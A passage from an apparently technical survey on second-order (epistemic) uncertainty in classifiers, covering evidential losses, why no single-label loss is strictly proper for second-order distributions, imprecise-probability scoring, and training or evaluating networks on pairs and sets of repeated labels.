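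Ni and colleagues recognise that the function can become arbitrarily sharp, so they add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters of the wrong classes. The penalty doesn't apply to the observed label's parameter, which can still grow without limit on an unambiguous photograph. When labels conflict, λ again sets the spread. For a fair coin at λ = 0.005, one of the values that worked well in their tests, the best parameters are about 3.3 for each side after either ten or ten thousand balanced tosses.

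The benchmark results are nevertheless good. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 from five random starts and measured how well α₀ separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN's house numbers. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the method scored 91.7, compared with 79.1 for Sensoy's method and 86.9 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. When they trained on CIFAR-100, the more flexible family did better, scoring 75.4 against 73.3. Much of this success depends on the added penalty. On a collection of bird photographs, removing it cut the average detection score from 72.2 to 53.7 and the accuracy from 56.0% to 49.6%.

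The possibility function in step 2 comes close to the standard of reporting one's own belief, but it uses the likelihood alone instead of a posterior. The loss that Ni and colleagues minimise does not meet this standard and violates A1 and A2. Under this loss, the best report after one toss of a fair coin has unlimited evidence, while the best report after many tosses has a total of about 6.6, so more data makes the report less certain.

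In their experiment on CIFAR-100, however, the measured epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as they added training data, while with Sensoy's method it sometimes rose. The minimum of the loss doesn't depend on the amount of data, so the fall presumably comes from how the network fits and generalises.

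## Why no loss on single labels can reward an honest spread

The outer loss drives Q to a point mass, the inner loss leaves its spread undetermined, and a penalty makes the spread depend on λ. These are failures of particular losses. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) asks whether any loss can reward an honest spread the way proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities. No loss that compares a report with one label at a time can do this, and the proof takes three lines.

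### The expected loss of a report

Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the second-order distribution R when the label is y. The forecaster's actual belief is Q, which may differ from R. Her expected loss, S(R, Q), is the average of L(R, y) when θ is drawn from Q and y is then drawn from the first-order distribution θ. Bengs and colleagues call S a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(R, Q) for all Q and R, and strictly proper if S(Q, Q) < S(R, Q) whenever R differs from Q.

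1. For a given θ, the expected loss is Σₖ θₖ L(R, k).
2. L(R, k) doesn't depend on θ, so averaging over Q only replaces each θₖ with its mean, mₖ.
3. Therefore S(R, Q) = Σₖ mₖ L(R, k), which depends on Q only through its mean prediction.

The whole shape of the report can affect the loss, but only the mean of the belief can affect which report is best.

### A fair coin and a trick coin

Dora knows that her coin is fair. Emil knows that his has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. Dora has no epistemic uncertainty, and Emil has no aleatoric uncertainty. Both have a mean prediction of ½, so for any report R, both expect a loss of

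½ L(R, heads) + ½ L(R, tails).

If Dora's belief is the unique best report for Dora, it is also the unique best report for Emil, so Emil does best by reporting a belief he doesn't hold. Therefore no loss on a single label can be strictly proper, whether or not the loss is continuous, convex or includes penalties.

| Loss | Reporting Dora's belief | Reporting Emil's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Brier score | 0.25 | 0.50 |
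| Brier score of the mean prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score of the mean prediction, minus the report's variance | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Each loss in the table is the same for heads and tails, so Dora and Emil face the same choice in every row. Both should claim to have a fair coin under the outer Brier score, and a trick coin if the loss rewards variance.

Tossing more coins doesn't help if each coin is tossed only once. Suppose one factory makes only fair coins and another makes two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. If someone takes a million coins from each factory and tosses each coin once, the two sets of results have exactly the same distribution. Training a network on one label per photograph has a similar problem. Tossing a single coin a hundred times doesn't help either if the loss scores each toss separately and adds the scores, because every toss has the same mean.

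The argument also covers real-valued outcomes. The three normal-inverse-gamma distributions in the earlier table all average to the same Student-t, although the epistemic share of their variance ranges from 9% to 91%. A given report therefore has the same expected loss under all three beliefs, for any loss on a single observation.

The argument needs two different beliefs with the same mean prediction, and some restricted families, such as the Gammas over a Poisson rate, contain no such pair. If all beliefs and reports must be Gammas, log loss on the mean prediction is strictly proper, so a forecaster whose belief is a Gamma with shape 5 and rate 0.5 does best to report it. But this only gives her an incentive to report a belief she already has. Training on observed counts still fits the Gamma's width to the excess variation in the calls, as in the earlier example.

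### Losses that never punish honesty

Scoring the mean prediction by log loss or the Brier score is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report minimizes the expected loss, but so does any other report with the same mean. If Ben believes Beta(8, 4), his expected Brier score is 0.222 whether he reports Beta(8, 4), Beta(800, 400) or a point mass at two thirds. The outer Brier score isn't proper, because it adds the report's variance to the loss. Ben's expected loss is then 0.239 if he reports honestly and 0.222 if he reports the point mass.

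Every proper loss on one label is indifferent in this way. Suppose Q and R have the same mean. Since only the mean of a belief matters, S(R, Q) = S(R, R) and S(Q, R) = S(Q, Q). Propriety then gives

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(R, Q) = S(R, R) ≤ S(Q, R) = S(Q, Q),

so all of these are equal. Any loss that gave Emil the slightest reason to report his wide distribution would give Dora the same reason to misreport hers.

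A loss that equals 1 for every report is also proper under a definition that allows ties. In his 2024 talk, Hüllermeier uses such a definition and states, without further conditions, that no proper second-order loss exists. The constant loss is a counterexample to that version of the claim.

### The curve behind a proper loss

Theorem 4.4 of Bengs and colleagues characterises the proper losses by adapting a known result for ordinary forecasts. Let G(Q) = S(Q, Q) be the loss an honest forecaster expects. For the Brier score of a coin's mean prediction m, G(Q) is m(1 − m), a curve that bends downward.

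At m = 0.7, the curve has a height of 0.21 and a slope of −0.4. The tangent line at that point reaches 0.09 at m = 1 and 0.49 at m = 0, which are the Brier losses of a 70% forecast for heads and tails, respectively. A forecaster with a different mean who reports 70% expects a loss on this line, above the curve, so her expected loss would be lower if she reported her own mean.

The theorem generalises this picture. A loss is proper if and only if some concave function G satisfies

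L(Q, y) = G(Q) + G\*(Q, y) − Σₖ mₖ G\*(Q, k),

where G\*(Q, ·) is a supertangent of G at Q. It supplies the slopes of a flat surface that touches G at Q and never passes below it. For a strictly proper loss, G must be strictly concave and the surface must touch it only at Q.

But the supertangent has just one value per label, so the surface can tilt only when the mean changes. Dora's and Emil's beliefs have the same mean, as do all mixtures of the two, so G must be flat across them. The strict half of the theorem is therefore correct but applies to no loss.

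Theorem 4.6 has the same limitation. It states that a loss is proper exactly when its expected value never rises as one mixes more of the true belief into a wrong report. The expected value of a strictly proper loss would have to keep falling throughout the mixing, but for any proper loss it stays level between Emil's belief and Dora's. The proof by Bengs and colleagues uses the fact that S is linear in the belief, and the mean-only result follows in one more short step.

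### The impossibility theorems as worded

Their main theorems use a different argument. Theorem 5.1 covers class labels, and Theorem 5.2 covers real-valued outcomes. For each, they give two conditions and claim that a loss meeting either one can't be proper, even in the weak sense. Two of the four claims are false as worded, and a third fails for three or more classes.

| Case | Condition on the loss | Is the claim right? |
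|---|---|---|
| 5.1(i) | It is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives the observed class a higher mean probability | No |
| 5.1(ii) | For some class y, a report A has a lower loss on y than a report B, although A gives y a lower mean probability. Summed over the other classes, A's extra loss compared with y is no larger than B's | For two classes only |
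| 5.2(i) | It is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its expected outcome is closer to the observed one | No |
| 5.2(ii) | For some first-order distribution p, another report has a lower loss than the point mass at p at almost every outcome near p's mean, and also on average over the outcomes farther away | Yes |

For two classes, the Brier score of the mean prediction is a counterexample to 5.1(i). Let e be the mean probability that a report gives to class 1. The loss is (1 − e)² if class 1 occurs and e² if class 0 occurs. Both are continuous, and each falls exactly when the report gives a higher mean probability to the class that occurred, so the score meets the whole condition even though it is proper.

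The proof goes wrong where it compares an honest report Q, with a small e, to a point mass R on "certainly class 0". To show that R has the lower expected loss, it needs

e < 1 / (1 + [L(R, 1) − L(Q, 1)] / [L(Q, 0) − L(R, 0)]),

and it relies on continuity to find a suitable Q. With the Brier score, the first bracket is 1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e² and the second is e². The right-hand side is then e/2, so the requirement is e < e/2, which no positive e satisfies. Making e smaller lowers the bound just as quickly.

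With three or more classes, the Brier score doesn't meet the condition, because it also depends on how the report divides the remaining probability. Log loss on the mean prediction does meet it if one allows infinite losses, as the paper's general definition does. Bengs and colleagues' January 2023 preprint and the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, have the same condition and proof step. The published version defends the restriction to two classes at more length but doesn't repair the inequality. This objection rests on the algebra above, not on a published erratum.

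The condition in 5.1(i) implies that two reports with the same mean have the same loss, so it excludes the outer losses. If a coin lands heads, for example, the outer log loss is 0.379 for Beta(7, 3) and 0.371 for a point mass at 0.69, although the point mass gives heads a slightly lower mean probability. Bengs and colleagues nevertheless describe 5.1(i) as covering losses with too small a penalty, which favour narrow reports.

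This pair falls under 5.1(ii) instead. If the coin lands tails, the point mass again has the lower loss, 1.171 against 1.329. With two classes, whenever the condition in 5.1(ii) holds, one report has a lower loss than the other whichever label occurs. Someone who believed the report with the higher loss would never make it, so the loss isn't proper. The theorem does therefore rule out the unpenalised outer log loss, but under the condition that the paper associates with a bias towards flat distributions.

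With three classes, 5.1(ii) breaks down because the condition adds up the losses on the other classes without weights, while the proof weights them by their probabilities. Take the Brier score of the mean prediction again:

| Mean prediction | Loss on class 1 | Loss on class 2 | Loss on class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| A: (0.49, 0.255, 0.255) | 0.390 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

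A has a lower loss than B on class 1 despite giving it less probability. A's summed extra loss on the other two classes is 0.94, below B's 1.00, so the condition holds. But someone whose belief is B assigns no probability to class 3. Her expected loss is 0.500 if she reports B and 0.625 if she reports A, so she honestly reports B.

For real-valued outcomes, the squared error of the mean prediction is a counterexample to 5.2(i), just as the Brier score is to 5.1(i). The proof mixes two first-order distributions, with weight w on the second, and for this loss the inequality it needs becomes w < w/2, which is false for any weight. Case 5.2(ii) is sound, but it nearly restates the definition of improper, because adding its two inequalities shows that someone certain of p expects a lower loss from the other report.

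It does apply to deep evidential regression with its penalty, as the paper's Proposition 5.3 states. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a known variance. To report this certainty, she would need infinite ν and α, which would make the penalty |y − 3| × (α + 2ν) infinite at every temperature except 3. Any report with finite parameters would give her a lower expected loss.

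The case against evidential training holds despite these errors, because the mean-only argument doesn't depend on any of the conditions. That argument shows that no strictly proper loss exists if the loss uses one label and the family of beliefs includes two with the same mean. This is a stronger result than the published conclusion that the results "do not completely exclude existence" of a suitable loss.

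### Forecasts that are sets

A related obstacle arises with imprecise forecasts, which give a set of probabilities, such as "between 50% and 70%", instead of a distribution over them. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) adapts the Brier score to forecasts that state a lower and an upper probability, and shows that no real-valued score for such forecasts is strictly proper.

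In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result slightly and use it to argue that two views held by the philosopher Jim Joyce are incompatible. The first is that beliefs are rational or irrational in virtue of their accuracy. The second is that a set of probability functions models belief better than a single function does.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a stronger version. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set, and they show that such a score must be the same for all forecasts. For example, the set of a forecaster who has no idea how a coin will land includes certainty of heads and certainty of tails, so reporting "no idea" must score at least as well as reporting "exactly 70% heads", whichever side comes up. But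 a forecaster who believes the chance of heads is exactly 70% must expect to score at least as well by saying so as by reporting "no idea". Both can hold only if the two reports get the same score as each other, whichever side comes up.

The two impossibility results have different causes. Someone with a second-order distribution averages over it, so she can always compare two reports, but her spread doesn't affect the result. Someone with a set doesn't average, so her imprecision affects the comparison and often leaves her unable to say which report is better. Useful proper scores therefore exist for second-order distributions, such as the Brier score of the mean, while a proper score for sets can't depend on the forecast.

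Singh and colleagues also report Schoenfield's 2017 result that any continuous score for sets of probabilities either degenerates or fails to calibrate in natural decision contexts. In their own scheme, the person who will use the forecast announces how she will combine the probabilities in the set, for example by averaging them or by assuming the worst case, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. An honest report is then never worse for the forecaster than any other, but no rule that respects unanimous preferences within the set makes it uniquely best. They obtain strict propriety by making the rule random.

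For a coin, the mechanism could work as follows.

1. The forecaster reports an interval, such as 0.5 to 0.7.
2. The user draws a weight w between 0 and 1, from a distribution she has announced in advance.
3. She takes the point that lies a fraction w of the way along the interval and scores it with the Brier score.
4. The forecaster judges this score with the point at the same fraction w of her own interval.

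If the forecaster's true set is 0.5 to 0.7, only reporting that whole interval matches her own point at every w. Reporting 0.6 alone would add an average of 0.0033 to her expected loss when all weights are equally likely. The user also needs a continuous range of actions. Singh and colleagues set up the problem with a finite number of actions, which means nearby probabilities lead to the same action and earn the same score.

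The mechanism depends mainly on the fourth step, which makes a strong assumption about the forecaster. Someone with a uniform second-order distribution from 0.5 to 0.7 expects 60% heads whatever weight the user draws. She does best by reporting the single point 0.6, so the mechanism wouldn't recover her spread. It can elicit sets from people who don't average over the possible probabilities, but it doesn't help train a network to output a Dirichlet.

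Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep the ordinary Brier score and look at which single forecasts a person would consider acceptable. The answer depends on her decision rule:

| Belief about the probability of heads | Forecasts that are best for some probability in the set | Forecasts that no single rival beats throughout the set | Forecast with the best worst case |
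|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 0 or 1 | 0 and 1 | Everything from 0 to 1 | ½ |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | Everything from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |

With any strictly proper score, the acceptable forecasts under the rule in the second column reproduce the set exactly, so they distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin. Someone who looks only at the worst case would forecast ½ for both. This approach avoids the impossibility result because nobody scores the set itself, and an observer instead infers it from the choices a person would be willing to make. A network can't learn from a list of acceptable forecasts in the usual way, because training needs a number for each report.

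### Whether second-order learning must be Bayesian

Bengs and colleagues again conclude that second-order learning must be Bayesian rather than frequentist, because the true probability for a given input is constant.

Linearity does support one part of this. If a fixed loss scores each of a coin's N tosses separately, the total loss of a report R is N × Σₖ fₖ L(R, k), where fₖ is the observed frequency of outcome k. For given frequencies, the number of tosses therefore doesn't affect which report has the lowest loss. The earlier result for log loss and the Brier score thus holds for every loss of this kind, including those with a fixed penalty per label.

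The conclusion "necessarily Bayesian" doesn't follow from this. The scoring-rule argument concerns whether a forecaster will report a belief she already holds, so it can't settle how she should form one. Frequentist methods can also express uncertainty that shrinks with more data. The exact 95% confidence interval for the coin's probability of heads runs from 0.35 to 0.93 after seven heads in ten flips, and from 0.67 to 0.73 after 700 in 1,000. This interval uses no prior, and in repeated experiments it contains the true probability at least 95% of the time.

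Unlike a confidence interval, the bootstrap provides a second-order distribution. Ben could resample his ten tosses with replacement many times and record the frequency of heads each time. If all ten tosses were heads, the result would have no spread, like the estimated reference distribution. This is a serious defect, but it is unrelated to the theorem. If Q must be a probability distribution for θ given the data, Ben does need a prior, because of the rules of probability rather than any result about losses.

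The theorem also doesn't exclude loss minimisation in general. Ben's posterior minimises the objective of Bissiri and colleagues, because that objective contains one divergence for the whole data set and so isn't a sum of fixed losses on single labels.

We can score a forecast of a constant, such as the length of a river, once someone has measured it, so the true probability being constant isn't the obstacle either. If someone measured the bias of Ben's coin as 0.7, we could score his report by minus the logarithm of its density at 0.7. Beta(8, 4) would get −1.08 and the uniform distribution 0. This score is strictly proper for reports that have a density. Bengs and colleagues cite 1971 work by Murphy and von Holstein on scores of this type, which compare a second-order distribution with a probability.

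A loss on single labels cannot reward an honest spread because nobody can observe the true probability for a photograph. Several labels for the same photograph provide some of the missing information if the loss scores them jointly. For example, two tosses are enough to tell Dora's belief from Emil's, because Emil's coin can never show one head and one tail.

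## Scoring several labels together

Dora knows her coin is fair. Emil knows his has two identical sides, but not whether they are heads or tails. Ben hasn't tossed his coin yet and holds a uniform belief about its probability of heads. All three give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss. But for two tosses of the same coin, Dora gives a probability of 1/2 that the results match, Ben gives 2/3, and Emil gives 1.

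The difference comes from the spread of Q. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, two heads have probability θ². The average of θ² over Q is m² + v, where m is the mean of Q and v is its variance. Two tails similarly have probability (1 − m)² + v, so the tosses match with probability

m² + (1 − m)² + 2v.

For a mean of ½, this is ½ + 2v. The variance is 0 for Dora, 1/12 for Ben and 1/4 for Emil.

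A loss on the pair can therefore depend on the variance of the belief, which no loss on a single label can do. The joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a report gives to the observed pair, in order. These are the expected losses:

| Actual belief | Reporting Dora's belief | Reporting Ben's belief | Reporting Emil's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's | 1.386 | 1.445 | infinite |
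| Ben's | 1.386 | 1.330 | infinite |
| Emil's | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.693 |

Each forecaster does best by reporting honestly. The joint log loss equals the log loss on the first toss plus the log loss on the second toss, predicted after seeing the first. After one head, Ben raises his probability of heads to 2/3 and Emil raises his to 1, but Dora stays at 1/2. Scoring the two tosses separately and adding the scores leaves out this update.

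If every belief and report must be a Beta distribution, the joint log loss on pairs is strictly proper, because the mean and variance determine a Beta. The same is true of Dirichlets. But the incentive to report honestly can be weak. If Ben believes Beta(8, 4), reporting a point mass at two thirds raises his expected loss by only 0.003.

### From pairs to moments

With more than two classes, the probability that the first label is i and the second is j is the average of θᵢθⱼ over Q. Subtracting the product of the means of θᵢ and θⱼ gives their covariance. The distribution of label pairs therefore determines the mean and covariance matrix of Q, but nothing else about its shape.

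Longer runs of tosses give more information about a forecaster's belief Q. The probability of k heads in a row is the average of θᵏ, which is the k-th moment of Q, and the probability of any other sequence of k tosses depends only on the first k moments. Suppose another forecaster is sure that the coin's bias is either 0.211 or 0.789, with even odds. Her belief has the same mean and variance as Ben's uniform belief, and because both are symmetric around ½, the third moments agree too. Their predictions therefore differ only with four or more tosses. Ben gives four heads a probability of 0.200, and she gives it 0.194.

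All the moments together determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so predictions for arbitrarily many tosses determine Q. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse for exchangeable predictions, where the order of the outcomes doesn't affect their probability. In the summary given in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), exchangeable data are independent draws once we fix some hidden random quantity. For a coin, that quantity is θ and its distribution is Q. Someone with exchangeable predictions about an endless series of tosses therefore has a second-order distribution, even if she never thinks about θ.

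The series has to be infinite. A forecaster who is sure that two tosses will differ also makes exchangeable predictions, but no Q with mean ½ gives a match zero probability, because its variance would have to be −¼. Networks that predict pairs of labels can likewise output probabilities that no Q produces.

### Joint predictions as a test

Osband and colleagues use joint predictions to evaluate already trained networks. In their example, people may label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck", and a network gives each label 50%. If the network does this because people are split, knowing one person's label doesn't help it predict the next person's. But if it does so because it hasn't learned what the drawing shows, the second label will match the first.

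A network with a small loss on single labels can provably lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal ones. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves related results for several kinds of problem, including bandits, which involve repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. On the artificial data of *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for joint predictions, the methods tested differed little on single labels but clearly on ten labels at a time.

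The labels can also belong to different inputs. Two random photographs are usually almost unrelated, so a test would need very many photographs before joint predictions mattered. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore proposes dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs at random, picks repeatedly from those two, and scores all the labels jointly. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applies the same procedure to preference predictions.

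Osband and colleagues designed the epinet to do well on such tests. It is a small network, attached to an ordinary one, that takes a random vector z as an extra input. Each z gives one point on the simplex, so random draws of z produce a Q. On ImageNet, a standard classifier with an epinet had a lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, despite having fewer parameters than two of them combined.

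Training uses log loss on single labels, averaged over z, with a penalty on large weights. This outer loss on its own favours a point mass. The spread comes from a fixed, random part of the epinet, which the trainable part learns to cancel mostly where training examples are plentiful. For linear regression with randomly perturbed labels, Osband and colleagues prove that the result approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as z gets longer. Their proof counts the penalty only once for the whole data set, as in Bayesian updating.

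ImageNet has one label per photograph, so a photograph drawn twice presumably has the same label both times. Scoring those labels together would not penalise a network for treating real ambiguity as ignorance.

### Training on pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict a pair of labels jointly. For ten classes, the network outputs a 10 × 10 table of probabilities, and training minimises the joint log loss on two independent labels for each input. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

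Let p(y) be the predicted probability of label y, and let p(y | y) be the predicted probability that the second label is y, given that the first one was. The estimated variance of the true probability is

p(y) × [p(y | y) − p(y)].

For Ben's uniform belief this is ½ × (2/3 − ½) = 1/12, as it should be.

A network is second-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs it doesn't distinguish, its reported mean and covariance match those of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the pair predictions are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Unlike Hoarau's epistemic calibration, this criterion constrains the spread. If a network meets it, the reported variance equals the average squared error of the predicted probability, which gives a confidence interval. For example, if such a network reports 50% with a variance of 0.0005, at least 95% of the inputs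 in that group have true probabilities between 40% and 60%.

Real networks aren't perfectly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for two-class problems. The squared error on one label mixes the network's error, (θ − p)², with the coin's randomness. With two labels, the average of

(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)

is just (θ − p)², because the labels are independent once θ is fixed. Comparing this product with the reported variance on a separate set of pairs shows how much wider the intervals have to be. The corrected intervals require no assumptions about the true probabilities, but their coverage is an average over inputs. They can be wrong much more often for one particular kind of input.

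Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from at least 50 people for each of 10,000 photographs. They treated the fraction of people who chose a label as its true probability. They pretrained all the networks on another dataset with three labels per photograph, then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning and half for evaluation. The competing methods received the same two labels as separate examples. In a harder version of the task, Johnson and colleagues added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

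| Method | Predicted squared error | Actual squared error | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Sensoy's evidential method | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

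SNGP is a network design based on Gaussian processes. The ensemble's estimated variance is the same on both tasks, although its actual error nearly triples. The evidential method's large error comes mostly from its mean prediction, so its row is weak evidence about its spread. The pair-trained networks sometimes overfitted and produced negative variance estimates, and Johnson and colleagues added a small penalty to discourage this.

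They also trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about digits of π. They measured its confidence in a statement by p(y)/p(y | y), the statement's probability before the model sees it as someone else's answer divided by its probability afterward. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, the ratio was 0.094 for a statement that the digit is spelled "seven" and 0.53 for a statement that it is even. One digit in ten is a seven, and half of all digits are even. If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. This bound mostly held, but a few malformed statements had ratios of about 10,000, whereas a calibrated model's ratios would never exceed 1.

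*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair prediction to regression, where the correlation between two predicted outcomes measures epistemic uncertainty. Two temperatures measured under the same conditions have the same μ, so their covariance is the variance of μ. The three normal-inverse-gamma reports with identical losses on single temperatures predict correlations of 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, so scoring pairs would distinguish them.

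### Beyond two labels

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to k labels per input. Its ideal is a network whose Q matches the distribution of true probabilities across all inputs that receive that Q. For each such group of inputs, the average entropy over Q then equals the average aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the true distributions to their mean.

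With k labels, one can check only whether Q predicts the right distribution of k-label results. Ahdritz and colleagues show that a network that passes this check is at most K/(2√k) from the ideal, where K is the number of classes and the largest possible distance is 2. For ten classes and 50 labels, this bound is 0.71, which guarantees little. The first k moments are much easier to get right, and some measures of uncertainty need only two of them.

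One such measure is the Brier entropy, 4θ(1 − θ), whose average over a group is twice the probability that two labels disagree. The paper's general theorem requires about 74,000 labelled pairs per group to estimate this average within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the disagreement rate reduces this to about 740. For Shannon entropy, the number of labels per input must also grow as the required error shrinks, and the sample size guaranteed to suffice grows exponentially.

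The simplest method does not change the trained network. It groups photographs by the network's ordinary prediction, collects k labels for each photograph in a calibration set, and calculates how often each class appears among a photograph's labels. The Q for a group is the collection of these frequencies. On CIFAR-10H, the average error in aleatoric uncertainty was 0.307 with two labels, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. The error was 0.308 for an ensemble of eight networks and 0.307 for an epinet.

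Part of this improvement comes from how the method computes entropy. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives frequencies of 0 and 1 and an entropy of zero. The average entropy of the frequencies is therefore only half the true entropy, even though the rate at which the two tosses disagree is enough to show that the coin is fair. The last figure also makes the method look better than it is, because the "true" probabilities are themselves frequencies from about 50 labels.

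The size of the errors is also puzzling. Frequencies from a few labels have less entropy on average than the true probabilities, so the two-label method's error shouldn't exceed the average true entropy by more than sampling noise. Ahdritz and colleagues give that average as 0.17, well below the method's error of 0.307. They may have used different units or weighted the groups differently, so the trend across k is more informative than the individual values.

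FER+ has ten labels for each of about 36,000 pictures of faces. With k = 4, this method had an error of 0.139 on FER+, compared with 0.355 for a network trained directly on the k labels. The two methods group the pictures differently, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Another way around the single-label problem is to train the network on probabilities instead of labels. Suppose three networks in an ensemble give a photograph a 60%, 70% and 80% probability of "cat". A Beta is a distribution over probabilities, so we can fit one to these three values by maximum likelihood, which gives a mean of 0.7 and a concentration of about 31. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trains a single student network to output such a distribution for every input, minimising the negative log density at the ensemble members' predictions. As *Scaling Ensemble Distribution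 Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) points out, ordinary distillation loses the disagreement between members because it trains the student on their average prediction.

This loss is strictly proper for distributions with a density, but it rewards the student for matching the teacher's spread. Thirty networks would give the same Beta as three if their predictions were equally spread out. If the ensemble members agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the student will be confident too. A perfect student of the ensemble in the table would predict a squared error of 0.014 on the harder task, where the actual error was 0.148.

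The kind of uncertainty the student copies depends on the teacher. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior as the teacher, so the student inherits the prior and the errors of the approximation. If the teacher is a set of networks trained on resampled data, the student learns the bootstrap's spread.

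The Dirichlet also limits what the student can copy, because it has one concentration for all classes. It can't represent a teacher that is sure of the probability of "cat" but unsure how the rest divides between "dog" and "fox". *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* acknowledges that the Dirichlet may be too limited. Training also has trouble converging when there are many classes. The work on proxy targets remedies this by first fitting a Dirichlet to the ensemble and then minimising the reverse KL divergence from the student's Dirichlet to the fitted one, as described in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025).

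### Variation between inputs and belief about one input

Johnson and Ahdritz recover how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike. If a factory's coins have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all look the same, the correct variance to report for each coin is 1/12. This remains true after training on two tosses from each of a million coins. The variance shrinks only if the network learns to tell the coins apart.

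Ben's posterior instead describes his belief about one fixed coin after ten tosses, and joint scoring doesn't produce this belief from the data. If we score his seven heads and three tails as a single outcome, the joint log loss of a report Q is minus the logarithm of the average of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ over Q. That average is highest when Q is a point mass at 0.7, which gets a loss of 6.11, against 7.19 for Ben's uniform prior. Joint scoring rewards a forecaster for reporting a belief she already has, but choosing Q after the tosses to fit one coin's results still leads to false certainty.

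The two kinds of spread coincide when the limited data are part of the input. Suppose a network is given the results of ten tosses of each of many coins from the factory and has to predict two more tosses of each. For coins that landed heads seven times, training on pairs would teach the network the mean and variance of Ben's Beta(8, 4), because the biases of the factory's coins match his uniform prior.

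A photograph classifier's own ignorance is harder to treat this way, because the classifier has only one training set. Fresh pairs can measure its error, whatever the cause, but the classifier could also use them to correct its predictions. After that correction, only the variation within each group remains.

### Where repeated labels come from

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* notes that the vast majority of data sets have a single outcome per input. Repeated labels exist mainly where people can judge the same item independently, as when several doctors read an X-ray. They are expensive to collect, since CIFAR-10H required more than 500,000 labels for 10,000 photographs, and FER+ required about 360,000 labels. With a fixed budget, labeling one photograph twice leaves another unlabeled, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide the budget between repeated labels and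 new photographs. Their calibration method reduces the cost because only the calibration set needs repeated labels. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest collecting pairs of labels only for fine-tuning, the final stage of training.

Training directly on more labels also requires a larger output. With ten classes, and if order is ignored, two labels have 55 possible results, five have 2,002 and ten have 92,378.

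The labels must also be independent. If half of all people call a drawing a rabbit and half call it a duck, asking the same person twice will usually produce two matching labels. A network trained on such pairs would represent the disagreement between people as uncertainty about the label probabilities.

A teacher network can supply any number of labels, but the student then learns how uncertain it is about the teacher's probabilities, which may themselves be wrong. Some outcomes can have only one label, such as the course of a patient's illness, which happens only once. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limitation as inherent to the task.

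## How trained networks behave in simulations and benchmarks

Most second-order networks learn from one label per input. Theory gives the minimum of their loss on the training inputs, but training may stop well short of it, and the theory doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. Experiments are needed to find out what spread the networks predict in practice and whether it is useful.

### A simulation with a known answer

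Jürgens and colleagues compared trained networks with the reference distribution, the spread of predictions across retrained models, on a problem simple enough to plot. Each input is a number x, and the probability of class 1 is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, where this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. The networks also made predictions for x between 0.5 and 1, where they had no training data.

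The reference distribution came from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh training set. This was repeated for training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The second-order networks had the same two hidden layers and also trained for 5,000 passes through the data, but they output the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The penalty was an entropy reward with λ = 0.01. In a second experiment, 40 networks with different starting weights trained on the same 1,000 points for up to 15,000 passes.

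| Loss | Reported spread after 5,000 passes | Parameters in the longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Outer, no penalty | Almost a point mass | Still growing after 15,000 passes |
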